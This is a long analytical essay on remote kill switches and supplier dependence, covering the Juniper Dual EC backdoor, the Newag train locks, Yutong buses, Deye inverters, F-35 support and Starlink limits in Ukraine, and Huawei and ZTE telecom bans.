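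The proof for Dual EC is less complete than for Crypto AG, where the owners' own history describes the operation. Nobody has publicly produced *d* for the official points. The risk also differed between the versions from RSA, Microsoft and OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a collection of research on the generator, notes that the basic attack does not account for how much output a product reveals, whether it mixes in other data or whether its code works properly. Customers could usually switch to another generator in the same software, so the fact that they abandoned Dual EC does not show that they would have given up a product they needed.

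### The changed constant at Juniper

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software for its NetScreen firewalls. Companies used the firewalls to encrypt connections between offices. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, compared versions of the software to find out what the intruders had done.

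Juniper had used Dual EC with its own *Q* instead of the official one. In 2013 it had assured customers that a second generator processed the output before anyone could see it. Checkoway and colleagues found that a programming error skipped this step, so the devices sent raw Dual EC output over the network. Other changes in the same 2008 release made the output easier to exploit. The intruders then only had to replace Juniper's *Q* with another point. If they knew the new point's relation to *P*, they could record a customer's encrypted traffic and read it without touching the device again. The researchers demonstrated this by installing their own *Q* on a real NetScreen firewall and decrypting a connection.

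The designer of such a backdoor might expect to be the only one able to use it, but an intruder could take it over by changing one constant. The firewall would keep working normally, so its owner would have no reason to look for a fault. Juniper's assurance was also wrong, although Checkoway and colleagues did not establish that the company knew this. Buyers therefore need to ask whether a supplier understands its own product, as well as whether it is honest.

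The intruders had also altered the password check so they could log in remotely as administrators. With that access they could have cut off the network behind a firewall, although Juniper reported no such sabotage.

### Sales after the 2013 disclosures

Snowden's documents gave foreign customers a reason to distrust American technology in general. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, estimated that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years as a result. The lower figure was based on losing about 10 percent of the foreign market to competitors, and the higher figure on losing 20 percent. Forrester, a market research firm, estimated that the industry could lose up to $180 billion.

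No collapse followed the disclosures. Amazon's cloud business, the largest of its kind, grew from about $3 billion in sales in 2013 to about $12 billion in 2016. That growth does not refute the smaller forecast, which concerned sales that American companies would otherwise have made, because they could have lost a tenth of their foreign customers and still grown quickly in a booming market. Total sales also reflect falling prices, new services and the general move to cloud computing, so they can't isolate the effect of the disclosures. A convincing estimate would need to compare American suppliers with similar foreign ones before and after June 2013, preferably in countries that learned different amounts about American spying.

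In November 2013, the American network equipment maker Cisco reported that quarterly orders had fallen by 25 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Russia. Its executives said that the spying revelations had made some customers in China hesitate, but they also blamed weak demand across developing economies. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the revelations but does not prove that they caused the decline.

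Brazil's choice of a fighter jet is even harder to interpret. In December 2013 it picked the Swedish Gripen over Boeing's F/A-18, three months after reports that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff. An unnamed official told Reuters that the spying had ruined Boeing's chances. The government publicly cited performance, cost and Sweden's willingness to share technology, any of which could have decided the choice. The Gripen also has an American engine, so Brazil still depended on American export approval.

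Germany was more open about its motive. In June 2014 the interior ministry announced that it would end a contract under which the American telecommunications company Verizon carried some government traffic. It cited the ties between foreign intelligence services and companies that the NSA affair had exposed, and gave the work to Deutsche Telekom. The German state owned part of Deutsche Telekom, so officials may also have wanted to favour a domestic supplier. But Deutsche Telekom already ran some of the government's most sensitive networks, and Germany could act on its suspicion far more easily than Argentina or Chile could have in the 1980s.

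## Technical inspections of trains, buses and solar inverters

Swiss army engineers who tested a suspect Crypto AG machine in the 1980s could not tell whether anyone had tampered with it. A weakened cipher still encrypts, so the machine appears to work normally. A vehicle that won't start is easier to investigate, because engineers can look for the instruction that stops it, change that instruction and see whether the vehicle runs.

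### Polish trains that would not start

In spring 2022 an independent Polish workshop called SPS finished overhauling an Impuls train for the Lower Silesian Railways, but the train would not move. SPS had won a contract worth about $5.5 million to overhaul 11 of these trains, bidding about $750,000 less than their manufacturer, Newag. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), the onboard computer showed that the train was ready, but its motors received no power. A second train failed in the same way. Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system", but its 20,000 pages of maintenance instructions did not mention one. Each day a train stood in the workshop cost more than $1,000 in contractual penalties.

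SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group known for its success in hacking competitions. The available tools could load new software onto the train's computer but could not copy what was already there, so the researchers found a debugging interface and downloaded the memory byte by byte. They then looked for values that differed between computers from trains that ran and computers from trains that did not. A computer would work on a desk just long enough to show whether it was ready to power the motors, so they could change a value and test the result.

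By then the railway was preparing to drop SPS and give the work to Newag. The researchers corrected one last value and got the train to start less than an hour before the railway's representatives arrived at the workshop, and SPS kept the contract.

This showed that software had been keeping the train from running, and the researchers spent months finding out why. The code contained the coordinates of several workshops, including rival manufacturer Pesa's site next to the main railway station in Bydgoszcz. A train that spent at least ten days at one of these workshops would no longer run. Newag's own workshop was also on the list, but with an extra condition, presumably for testing. Other code locked a train when someone replaced a component with one that had a different serial number, or after a million kilometres. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet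 po tym co robiła* (2026) also describes a counter that locked trains after too many days out of service.

One train reported a broken compressor on 21 November 2022, but mechanics found nothing wrong with it. The train's software reported this fault if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The programmer had probably meant "any time after 21 November 2021", when the train was due for servicing, but the condition is true only in the last days of November and December. The train was away for servicing from before that date until January 2022, so the fault first appeared that November.

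Dragon Sector analysed 29 trains from several operators and found undocumented mechanisms in 24 of them. It also found that a certain sequence of button presses in the cab would clear a lock. After the press reported that SPS had got a train running, a software update removed this option from the trains. The researchers instead wrote a tool that removed the locks.

### Who wrote the code

Newag (2023) denied ever adding anything intended to cause breakdowns, and suggested that competitors might have altered the software. It said servicing trains it had already delivered brought in only about 5 percent of its revenue, so it had little to gain. The Lower Silesian trains had been out of its possession since 2017, and many people had physical access to them. It also argued that no hacker can tell from code alone who wrote it.

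That last argument is sound but limited. Dragon Sector has strong evidence that the locks existed, because changing the values made a stationary train run, but only circumstantial evidence of who wrote them. An outside saboteur would have needed a reason to disable trains at several competing workshops, and access to trains belonging to several operators. The update that removed the unlocking sequence also suggests that whoever maintained the software knew about the locks. In its later copyright suit, Newag states that Dragon Sector's experts installed no modified software, which would clear them of adding the locks, though not everyone else with access.

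Newag's development records, particularly dated copies of the software it delivered, could settle the question. Prosecutors in Kraków have taken this approach. Deputy justice minister Myrcha (2025) told parliament that the prosecutors planned to get a scientific institution's opinion on how the trains were built and when the software went into use. He said that identifying those responsible for the locks was one of the investigation's most important aims.

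Newag also said that remote interference was impossible because the control system was offline. But the locks needed no outside command, because whoever wrote them had set the triggering conditions in advance. In one train, the researchers also found a device connected to a mobile-phone modem, and the train's computer sent the device information about whether the train was locked. The researchers presumed that the device allowed remote communication, but they did not report anyone using it to send a command.

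Poland's rail regulator instead examined whether the trains were safe. Grabiec (2024), head of the prime minister's office, reported that it had found no breach of safety requirements and no legal basis for taking the trains out of service. The stoppages reported to the regulator had all happened during maintenance, which does not fit BadCyber's account of the train with the faulty date check. In December 2023, the competition office opened an inquiry into whether companies in the industry had abused a dominant position. By March 2024 it had sent more than 50 requests for information.

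Newag is suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two courts. According to Spider's Web, it wants more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. The cases were still pending in May 2026. *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki* (wPolityce) reports that the company was also asking parliament that month to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, a member who had raised the matter there. Newag said that an independent expert it had commissioned had not confirmed that the locks existed. A competitor of Newag had paid for Dragon Sector's work, so neither side's experts were disinterested. The expert's result would contradict Dragon Sector's only if he had examined the same versions of the software.

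The copyright case could affect who is allowed to inspect a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Top System* that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors, even if this involves disabling a function. In its white paper on the affair, Newag (2025) replies that the railway never bought a licence for the control software, so neither the railway nor anyone working for it was entitled to decompile the software. If the courts agree, a train's owner could need the manufacturer's permission to find out why the train had stopped.

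### A Chinese bus in a Norwegian mine

In summer 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses to find out what their manufacturers could do to them remotely. No breakdown had prompted the test. Ruter took the buses into a disused mine, where no mobile signal could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL.

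Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air. A Romanian SIM card gave the manufacturer access to the system that controls the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, which ruled out one route for spying. The testers also found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses. Before these were fixed, someone other than Yutong might also have been able to disable the bus.

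The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. But it was older, and Ruter tested only one bus of each make, so the difference may have more to do with when the buses were designed than where. A newer European bus would have been a better comparison.

Some newspapers overstated the results. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) cites a German outlet's claim that the test showed China could remotely control 850 buses in Norway. Ruter had found a way for Yutong to stop a bus, but it did not report stopping one that way or accuse Yutong of ever having done so.

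Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the vehicle's controls. This conflicts with Ruter's finding about the battery and power system. Even if Yutong has always asked for approval, it could start sending updates without it, unless the bus itself blocks them.

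Ruter kept its buses. Their systems were not closely integrated, and all outside communication with critical systems went through a single point, so Ruter could easily cut it off. Ruter began building firewalls and a way to delay incoming messages so it could examine updates before they reached the bus. It also said it would set stricter security requirements for future purchases.

Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, had 262 Yutong buses and also looked for a way to close the security gap. One of its executives said the problem was Chinese electronics in all kinds of vehicles, rather than Chinese buses. In Britain, which had about 700 Yutong buses, the transport ministry began examining the risk with the National Cyber Security Centre. None of them announced that it would take the buses off the road in response to the test.

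### Solar inverters

A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and power grids use. Many inverters connect to their manufacturer's servers so that owners can monitor them and the manufacturer can update them. In November 2024, some owners in the United States and elsewhere found that their inverters, made by the Chinese company Deye, had stopped working. The screens displayed a message that owners could not use the device in their country and should return it to the supplier.

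The cause appears to have been a dispute over sales territories. Sol-Ark, an American company that sells Deye-made inverters under its own brand, had exclusive rights in the United States, and the blocked units had reached customers through other dealers. Deye said that an automatic authorisation check had blocked them, and Sol-Ark denied responsibility. An owner could not have told from the screen whether the inverter had followed a rule set at the factory or a command from China. Either way, the incident is better evidence of a working remote disable feature than Ruter's test, because inverters in customers' homes stopped working.

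In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries, according to two unnamed people. The report did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and no technical analysis accompanied it. The US Department of Energy said that undocumented functions might not be malicious. A manufacturer could, for example, use the same circuit board in several models and leave the radio unused in some of them.

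To show that such a radio could disable an inverter, investigators would need to establish that it had power, could connect to a network and could reach the control circuits. Ruter identified both the SIM card in its bus and the systems it led to, but the public evidence about the radios does not establish as much. A manufacturer may also not need a hidden radio, because the ordinary update connection may already give it enough control.

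Switching off thousands of solar inverters at once could destabilise a power grid. In November 2024 Lithuania passed a law to stop manufacturers in countries it considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations of more than 100 kilowatts. It applied to new installations from May 2025, and existing ones had another year to comply. Owners could keep their Chinese equipment if they blocked the manufacturer's access to the controls. Household systems are far below that threshold, so a manufacturer could still reach many small inverters at once.

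The EU has since begun to tighten its rules. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. Most of the act's other requirements take effect in December 2027. The act also requires manufacturers to provide security updates, which gives them a reason to keep the kind of connection that Lithuania restricts. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a separate law that would let the EU restrict equipment from high-risk suppliers in 18 critical sectors, including energy. The European Parliament and the member states must approve it before it can take effect.

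### What an inspection can prove

An inspection can prove that a lock exists, as it did in Poland, but proving that there is none is much harder. A test of how a product behaves may miss a lock whose condition has not yet been met. The train with the faulty date check, for example, would have passed on 20 November 2022. Reading the code can reveal a dormant condition, but the result applies only to that version, and almost every train that Dragon Sector examined had different software. If a product accepts new software signed by its manufacturer, the manufacturer can add a lock the day after the inspection. Britain kept a permanent centre for examining the code of Huawei, the Chinese telecom company, but even continuous inspection covers only the versions that the inspectors see.

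Inspecting a few units may also miss a lock that is present only in others. Suppose one bus in ten has a lock. An inspector who chooses one bus at random has a 90 percent chance of picking one without a lock, and an inspector who chooses ten still has a 35 percent chance of finding no lock. The odds of finding a lock are worse if the manufacturer chooses which buses to submit.

### Disconnecting a product or removing it

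Ruter and Lithuania responded to the risk by restricting remote connections to the equipment. This is fairly good evidence that they feared remote access, because a buyer mainly trying to protect domestic industry would have little reason to keep the foreign product. The restrictions don't show whether they feared disablement more than spying, since a firewall helps against both.

Duke Energy, an American electricity company, went further. In December 2023 it disconnected batteries made by the Chinese company CATL at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, after members of Congress raised security concerns. It later decided to remove them, although it said they had never been connected to the base's network. CATL denied that its batteries were a security threat. Duke may have doubted that disconnecting the batteries was enough, but political pressure would explain the removal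 equally well.

Disconnecting a product is cheaper than replacing it, but the buyer may lose remote diagnostics and have to install updates by hand. The buyer still depends on the manufacturer for parts and repairs. Disconnection does not prevent a shutdown triggered by a condition already stored in the product, so a firewall would not have kept the Polish trains running. Disconnecting vehicles may also become less practical as they take on more automated driving functions. Ruter described its present buses as a window of opportunity because it expects the next generation to be more integrated and harder to secure.

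## Procurement decisions on exported weapons

Ruter could keep its Chinese buses and put them behind a firewall. An air force cannot isolate a fighter jet from its supplier in this way, because the jet needs regular supplies of data, parts and keys to stay useful in war. Cutting the connection would itself cause the loss of capability that the buyer fears. The F-35 is the best-known case. Several of its 19 foreign partners and customers began to question their dependence on the United States in 2025.

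### The rumour of March 2025

The rumour that the F-35 has a kill switch gained attention after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine on 4 March 2025. A few days later the German newspaper Bild quoted Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at the defence company Hensoldt, who said it was more than a rumour. He offered no technical evidence, and added that Washington could ground the jets more easily by withholding the system that plans their missions. Hensoldt makes radars for the Eurofighter, a competitor of the F-35. The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025) describes how the story then spread on social media, where some people claimed that the jet's eight million lines of code contained a hidden backdoor. Nobody produced the code, a document or an engineer who had seen the backdoor.

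Belgium and Switzerland, which had both ordered the jet, denied the rumour. Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication the Americans could do this and that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. The Swiss defence ministry said nobody could block its jets from outside. The Pentagon's F-35 office also denied the rumour on 18 March.

These customers could do little to check for a hidden switch. The United States keeps the source code, and its rules forbid foreign operators to run independent tests outside the continental United States, according to The Aviationist. Belgium and Switzerland also had a reason to defend their purchases. But the denials are plausible, because the United States does not need a hidden switch. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, told Breaking Defense that foreign F-35s without American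 software updates could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down.

President Trump gave allies another reason to worry in 2025 when he mused about selling them jets with limited capabilities, according to CityNews' *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S* (2026). He was talking about the F-47, a fighter still in development, so the remark is evidence of his attitude to allies, not of anything built into the F-35.

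### What an F-35 needs from the United States

The jet's mission data file is a library of radars, missiles and other threats. The aircraft's computer uses it to identify what the sensors pick up and to plot the route least likely to be detected by enemy radar. Aviation journalist Bill Sweetman, quoted in The Aviationist, says that updates must be rapid and frequent during a conflict. A 90-person laboratory at Eglin, an American air base in Florida, does this work for Britain and Australia. Italy's air force produced its first file in 2022, which shows that allies can learn to do some of the work themselves. With an old file the jet would still fly, but it might not recognise a radar whose signals the enemy had changed.

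F-35 maintenance depends on a logistics system called ALIS, which the Pentagon is replacing with ODIN. Both systems track faults, order parts and help plan missions. Neither connects to the flight controls, so they can't stop a jet in the air. American officials have said a squadron can work for about 30 days without connecting to ALIS. After that, ground crews would have to rely increasingly on their own records.

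All F-35 operators draw spare parts from a shared pool, and the Pentagon owns the parts until they are installed. A customer therefore can't build up a large stock of its own as easily as it could with an older jet. The shared pool also makes it hard for smaller suppliers to cut off a single customer. When Britain suspended some arms export licences for Israel in September 2024, it exempted parts for the pool, arguing that it could not keep them from Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 programme. The United States manages the pool, so it could single out one customer more easily.

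Finally, the jet's secure radio links, its military GPS and the system that identifies it to friendly forces all use cryptographic keys. The keys expire, and the NSA controls the supply of American ones. They work like an expiring licence, except that the aircraft can still fly without them. Without current keys, its navigation would be easier to jam, and allied air defences might mistake it for an enemy. Many other NATO aircraft use the same systems, so buying a different jet would not remove this dependence.

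No country has lost all of this support for its F-35s, so the following table is an estimate based on how the systems work.

| Time without support | What the fleet could probably do | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| A few days | Fly and fight almost normally | Data on newly discovered threats |
| A few months | Fly fewer missions, at greater risk | Current mission data, new keys and many repairs |
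| A year | Keep a few jets flying with parts from the others | Most of its value against modern air defences |

Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 88 F-35* (2026) cites GAO's finding that only 25 percent of the American F-35 fleet could perform all its missions in 2025, while 44 percent could perform at least one. At those rates, a country with 30 jets would have about 13 fit for at least one kind of mission on a typical day, including seven or eight fit for every kind, even if no one withheld anything.

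The one-year estimate could be too pessimistic. Iran lost American support for its F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, yet flew them throughout its war with Iraq by stripping parts from some of the aircraft and smuggling in more parts. But the F-14 needed far less software, and a fleet that can still fly may not be able to survive combat.

### British and Israeli demands for control

Britain raised the problem long before the rumour. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Paul Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the F-35 unless it could operate and upgrade the jet independently. That May, President Bush and Prime Minister Blair jointly declared that Britain would retain "operational sovereignty" over its aircraft, and in December Britain signed up for the next stage of the programme. In 2009 an American official told Reuters that no partner would receive the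 source code. Britain had a promise that the United States could not break without losing some goodwill, but it still lacked the means to manage without American help.

Israel has more control over its F-35s than other buyers do. According to The Aviationist, it is the only country with permission to operate a fully independent system. Israel has added its own command and electronic warfare equipment, tests its own weapons on the jet and does heavy maintenance at home, but it still needs foreign parts. In February 2024 a Dutch court ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel from a warehouse there. Israel kept flying its jets, presumably with parts that arrived by other routes. Its arrangements suggest that much of the other customers' dependence comes from American policy, since the same aircraft can work with more local control.

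### Interruptions of support in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the best evidence of what happens when support stops. Forbes reported in March 2025 that the United States had ended its help with the jamming pods on Ukraine's F-16s. American specialists had reprogrammed the pods the year before to counter Russian radars. Without that help, the pods would have kept working, but less and less well as Russia changed its signals. The United States resumed aid on 11 March, probably too soon for the pods' performance to have declined much. The pause in aid is beyond doubt, but the evidence about the pods comes mainly from press reports. Maxar, an American satellite company, confirmed that Washington had suspended Ukraine's access to images the company supplied under a government programme.

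Officials in a supplier government may not know who stopped its deliveries. Kostina and Mazurenko (2025), in the news site Ukrainska Pravda, cite a Reuters investigation that found a verbal order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office had halted 11 flights carrying weapons to Ukraine about a month earlier. Trump was unaware of the order, and officials at the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department could not answer Ukraine's questions about it. The flights resumed within days.

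Ukraine also relies on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In 2022 Musk ordered a blackout in areas including Kherson and Donetsk because he feared that Russia would escalate the war, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026). Coverage near Crimea was not on, and Musk refused to enable it for a naval drone attack, his biographer Walter Isaacson said in 2023, correcting the better-known story that Musk had switched it off to stop the attack.

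Starshield, the government version of Starlink, was created partly because of concern about Musk's power. By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had connected about 3,000 terminals in Ukraine to it, according to LB.ua's *Наскільки Сили оборони України залежні від Starlink і які альтернативи є натомість* (2026). The limit on fast-moving terminals took effect without warning on the night of 13 October 2026, and some units lost their connection well below the reported 160 kilometres per hour. Operators lost control of drones for 10 to 20 seconds at a time, and interceptors could no longer chase Russia's jet-powered attack drones, which can reach 500 kilometres per hour according to Engadget's *Zelenskyy says Starshield has been slowed again, endangering Ukraine's defense*. The limit was a remote disable feature but not a kill switch, because the service still worked for slow-moving terminals.

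*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, in The Straits Times, attributes that claim to two American officials and a Western one who spoke to Reuters, and also reports a senior official's statement that the president had made no such request. The Wall Street Journal reported instead that Musk had ordered the slowdown. Musk admitted restricting ordinary Starlink, accusing Ukraine of breaking its terms of service, but said the US government controlled Starshield. The Pentagon's inspector general declined a request from nine senators to investigate. An army that uses such a service has to worry about the company as well as the company's government. The Pentagon itself has had this worry about an AI supplier.

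The timing fits hold-up, but nobody has established that the speed limit was part of US pressure on Ukraine. Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries for high fuel prices before the midterm elections and was pressing Ukraine to stop them. According to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones*, Zelensky said on 13 October that Washington had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless the attacks ended. The evidence for the second limit, in November, is weaker still. According to The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026), Zelensky said that Ukraine's military had ruled out random errors, but SpaceX told Ars Technica that nothing had changed.

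Ukraine could not respond by giving up Starlink. On 22 October its defence ministry signed a letter of intent with the Finnish companies Iceye and Nokia to explore a satellite network of its own. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, told Voice of America's *Чи існують альтернативи Starlink?* that an alternative was unlikely within three or four years. He also estimated that Starshield had been available about 95 percent of the time over the previous three years. That average does little to reassure a buyer if the outages come during a dispute with the supplier's government.

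### Exocet missiles and Syrian radar

People who believe in hidden switches often cite two older stories. In the first, France gave Britain secret codes to disable Argentina's French-made Exocet missiles during the Falklands War of 1982. The source is a 2005 book by Ali Magoudi, President Mitterrand's psychoanalyst. Magoudi wrote that Mitterrand told him on 7 May 1982 that Margaret Thatcher had threatened to use nuclear weapons against Argentina unless she got the codes. Mitterrand had died before the book appeared, and no document supports the claim. An Exocet struck the British supply ship Atlantic Conveyor on 25 May, so if Britain had received working codes, they did not protect that ship. France did give Britain technical information about the missile and held up further deliveries that might have reached Argentina, which would have helped even if the missiles had no switch.

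The second story is about the Israeli air raid of September 2007 on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria, whose air defences failed to respond. In 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported speculation that someone had used a backdoor in the radar's microprocessors to turn it off. An unnamed American contractor told the magazine that a European chipmaker had built chips with a remote kill switch, but nobody has publicly identified such a chip in a Syrian radar. Aviation Week had already reported a more conventional explanation, that Israel bombed a radar site, used jamming and broke into the air-defence network. The evidence for the Syrian story is therefore even weaker than for the Exocet one, which has a named witness.

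### What F-35 buyers did

The table gives the position of the main buyers in late November 2026.

| Country | Decision | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Ruled out the F-35 in August 2025, before ordering any | Spending defence money in Europe |
| Portugal | Undecided, and considering the F-35 again | In 2025, doubts about American reliability |
| Canada | Reviewing its plan for 88; committed to at least 16 | Cost, jobs, military needs and dependence |
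| Switzerland | Cut its planned order from 36 to about 30 | Price |
| Denmark | Decided to buy 16 more, for a total of 43 | Stronger defence |
| Belgium | Decided in 2025 to buy 11 more, for a total of 45 | NATO commitments |
| Britain | Announced 12 more in June 2025 | NATO's nuclear mission |
| Germany | Kept its order for 35; press reports of talks on more | Carrying American nuclear bombs |
| Poland and Finland | Taking delivery of 32 and 64 | Replacing older jets |

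No country in the table cancelled a signed contract for the F-35. Spain had never ordered the jet, and protecting its own industry, which helps build the Eurofighter, is enough to explain its decision not to buy. Portugal came closest to refusing the jet because of dependence on the United States. In March 2025 its defence minister, Nuno Melo, said the country had to consider how predictable its allies were, and mentioned possible limits on maintenance and parts. By October 2026 Portugal's foreign minister was again describing the F-35 as a serious candidate, according to Defence24's *Switzerland will pay more for fewer F-35s. Europe continues buying American fighters* (2026).

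Switzerland gave different reasons for two decisions about American weapons. It thought it had a fixed price for 36 F-35 jets, but the United States disagreed, so it reduced the order to stay near its budget. Some Swiss politicians called for cancelling the purchase after the United States imposed a 39 percent tariff in August 2025, but the government kept the jets. When the United States delayed Switzerland's Patriot air-defence missiles by four to five years, the government said it wanted a second system, preferably made in Europe, to reduce "dependence on a single supply chain and a single country". Bloomberg's *Swiss Reduce F-35 Order to 30, Mull European Air Defense System* (2026) reports both decisions. The government's budget explanation for the smaller jet order is more believable because it openly cited dependence as a reason for seeking a second missile system.

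Canada's motives for reviewing its F-35 purchase are the hardest to separate. Prime Minister Mark Carney began the review in March 2025, during a trade war and after Trump's threats of annexation. The expected cost had risen from 19 billion to 27.7 billion Canadian dollars, according to El Español's *Canadá recibe sus primeros F-35 de Lockheed Martin* (2026). Carney has said he will consider what each aircraft can do, how much it would make Canada depend on foreign suppliers and what economic benefits it offers.

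The alternative, Saab's Gripen E, would give Canada less American software and, according to Saab, about 10,000 jobs. Fear of disablement and industrial policy would therefore explain a decision to buy it equally well. Canada, like Brazil, would still need American export approval for the engine. The military case for the Gripen is disputed. CityNews' *Ottawa won't say if it penalized Gripen jets in 2021 analysis* (2026) reports that a leaked government evaluation gave the F-35 95 percent for military capability and the Gripen 33 percent, but a Swedish business publication claims that a penalty for risk lowered the Gripen's score.

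Western Standard's *Royal Canadian Air Force paper puts F-35 at centre of future fleet* reports that Canada has begun payments on 14 F-35s beyond the first 16, and that an air force discussion paper does not mention the Gripen. Yvan Blondin, a former commander of the Royal Canadian Air Force, warned that the F-35 would give a future American president leverage over how Canada uses its jets. On 23 November the Pentagon published a paper criticising the idea of a mixed fleet. Canadians might read it as a military argument or as an example of that leverage.

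### Why fear rarely stopped an order

Denmark shows the widest gap between stated fears and orders. In March 2025 Rasmus Jarlov, chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35, explaining that he could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Denmark's weapons if it refused. Seven months later Denmark decided to buy 16 more F-35s. The purchase shows that a government can judge the jet worth the risk even in an open territorial dispute with the country that would control any disable switch. It is not evidence that Jarlov was insincere, because he belonged to an opposition party and did not make the decision.

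The inequality in the economic section suggests why. The F-35's advantage over its rivals, *d*, is large for a country that needs a stealthy aircraft soon, and even larger for one that already has the pilots, hangars and mechanics for it. Denmark, Belgium and Britain were already flying the jet when they chose to buy more. Spain and Portugal, which had none, found it easier to refuse or wait. Germany is an exception. It had not yet received any F-35s when reports of further talks appeared, but it needs an aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, and IO+'s *Germany to buy more US F-35 jets* (2026) describes the F-35 as the only modern Western fighter certified for that mission.

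Choosing a different aircraft may also do little to reduce *q*. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence institute, pointed out that a country that already relies on American targeting, communications and munitions has bigger problems than the F-35's software. Buying the jet might lower the risk if the order pleases Washington. In that case, some purchases are concessions and should not be counted as evidence of trust.

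These orders suggest that the fear seldom outweighed the need for the aircraft, though they are not evidence that the fear was unfounded. The fear has had more influence on what governments plan to buy next. Switzerland wants European air defence, Ukraine is exploring its own satellites, and Canada has joined a British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme as an observer. New fighters take decades to develop, so allies that lost confidence in the United States in 2025 could still be buying F-35s in the 2030s.

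## Procurement decisions on Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment

Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecom equipment, were shut out of networks in several countries, partly because of fears about depending on them. Mobile operators could buy from Ericsson of Sweden or Nokia of Finland instead, though they often had to pay more. Similar fears seldom stopped governments from ordering the F-35, because those that wanted a stealth fighter quickly had few alternatives.

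### Why an operator depends on its supplier

A mobile network has an edge and a core. The edge is mainly the radios on masts and rooftops that connect to phones. The core checks that each phone belongs to a customer, routes calls and data, and handles billing. Both run on software that the supplier updates, and many operators also pay the supplier to maintain the equipment remotely.

A supplier could disable a telecom network through its normal access, without a hidden kill switch. American officials made this point about software updates in The Tribune's *Hobbling Huawei*, a 2019 Reuters investigation. A supplier's software had already disrupted a network by accident on 6 December 2018, when a certificate expired in Ericsson's core software and O2's customers in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day.

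Australia had let Huawei supply the edge of its 4G networks but not the core. In 5G, much of the core's work can move to computers near the masts, which reduces delays. Morrison and Fifield (2018) said in *Government provides 5G security guidance to Australian carriers* that the distinction between core and edge would disappear over time, so an intruder at the edge might affect the whole network. Britain thought it could keep the core and edge separate in 5G.

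An attacker who only wants to cut off phones does not need to reach the network's core. Simeon Gilding, a former official at Australia's electronic spy agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, pointed out in The Strategist's *5G choices* (2020) that whoever has access to the radios controls whether people can communicate. He acknowledged that this was already true of 4G, but planners expected power grids, water systems and hospitals to rely on 5G, so a shutdown would do far more harm.

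### Fear of spying and fear of disruption

Rogers and Ruppersberger (2012) made the first detailed official case against the companies in *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues*, written for the House intelligence committee. They warned that hidden hardware or software could let Beijing "shut down or degrade critical national security systems" in a crisis or war. They added that the ability to deny service would let a foreign government exert pressure. This is the danger of hold-up, and it exists even if nobody carries out the threat. They were at least as worried about spying, and they also wanted Congress to investigate Chinese subsidies, so commercial rivalry may have influenced them. The public part of the report identified no kill switch. ZTE replied, according to MPR News' *US panel* (2012), that excluding one or two Chinese companies was unfair and would do little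 for security.

Australia's later decision is better evidence of a specific fear of disruption. In early 2018 the Signals Directorate told its hackers to imagine they controlled a supplier of 5G equipment to another country. Hartcher recounts in *Red Zone* that they identified more than 300 risks and a countermeasure for each. The countermeasures included full access to the source code and hardware designs, and a rule that all updates take place in Australia. The directorate still concluded that it could not make the network safe. Someone who had helped design the equipment could know of an obscure command to turn it off, which an inspector could find only by taking the system apart.

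An unnamed senior intelligence official told Hartcher that the concern was China's ability "to switch things off", not the interception of phone calls, which was already a problem with older networks. Gilding likewise worried more about losing service than about data being exposed, because encryption can protect data but cannot keep a network running. He also doubted that code inspections could keep up with the supplier's updates.

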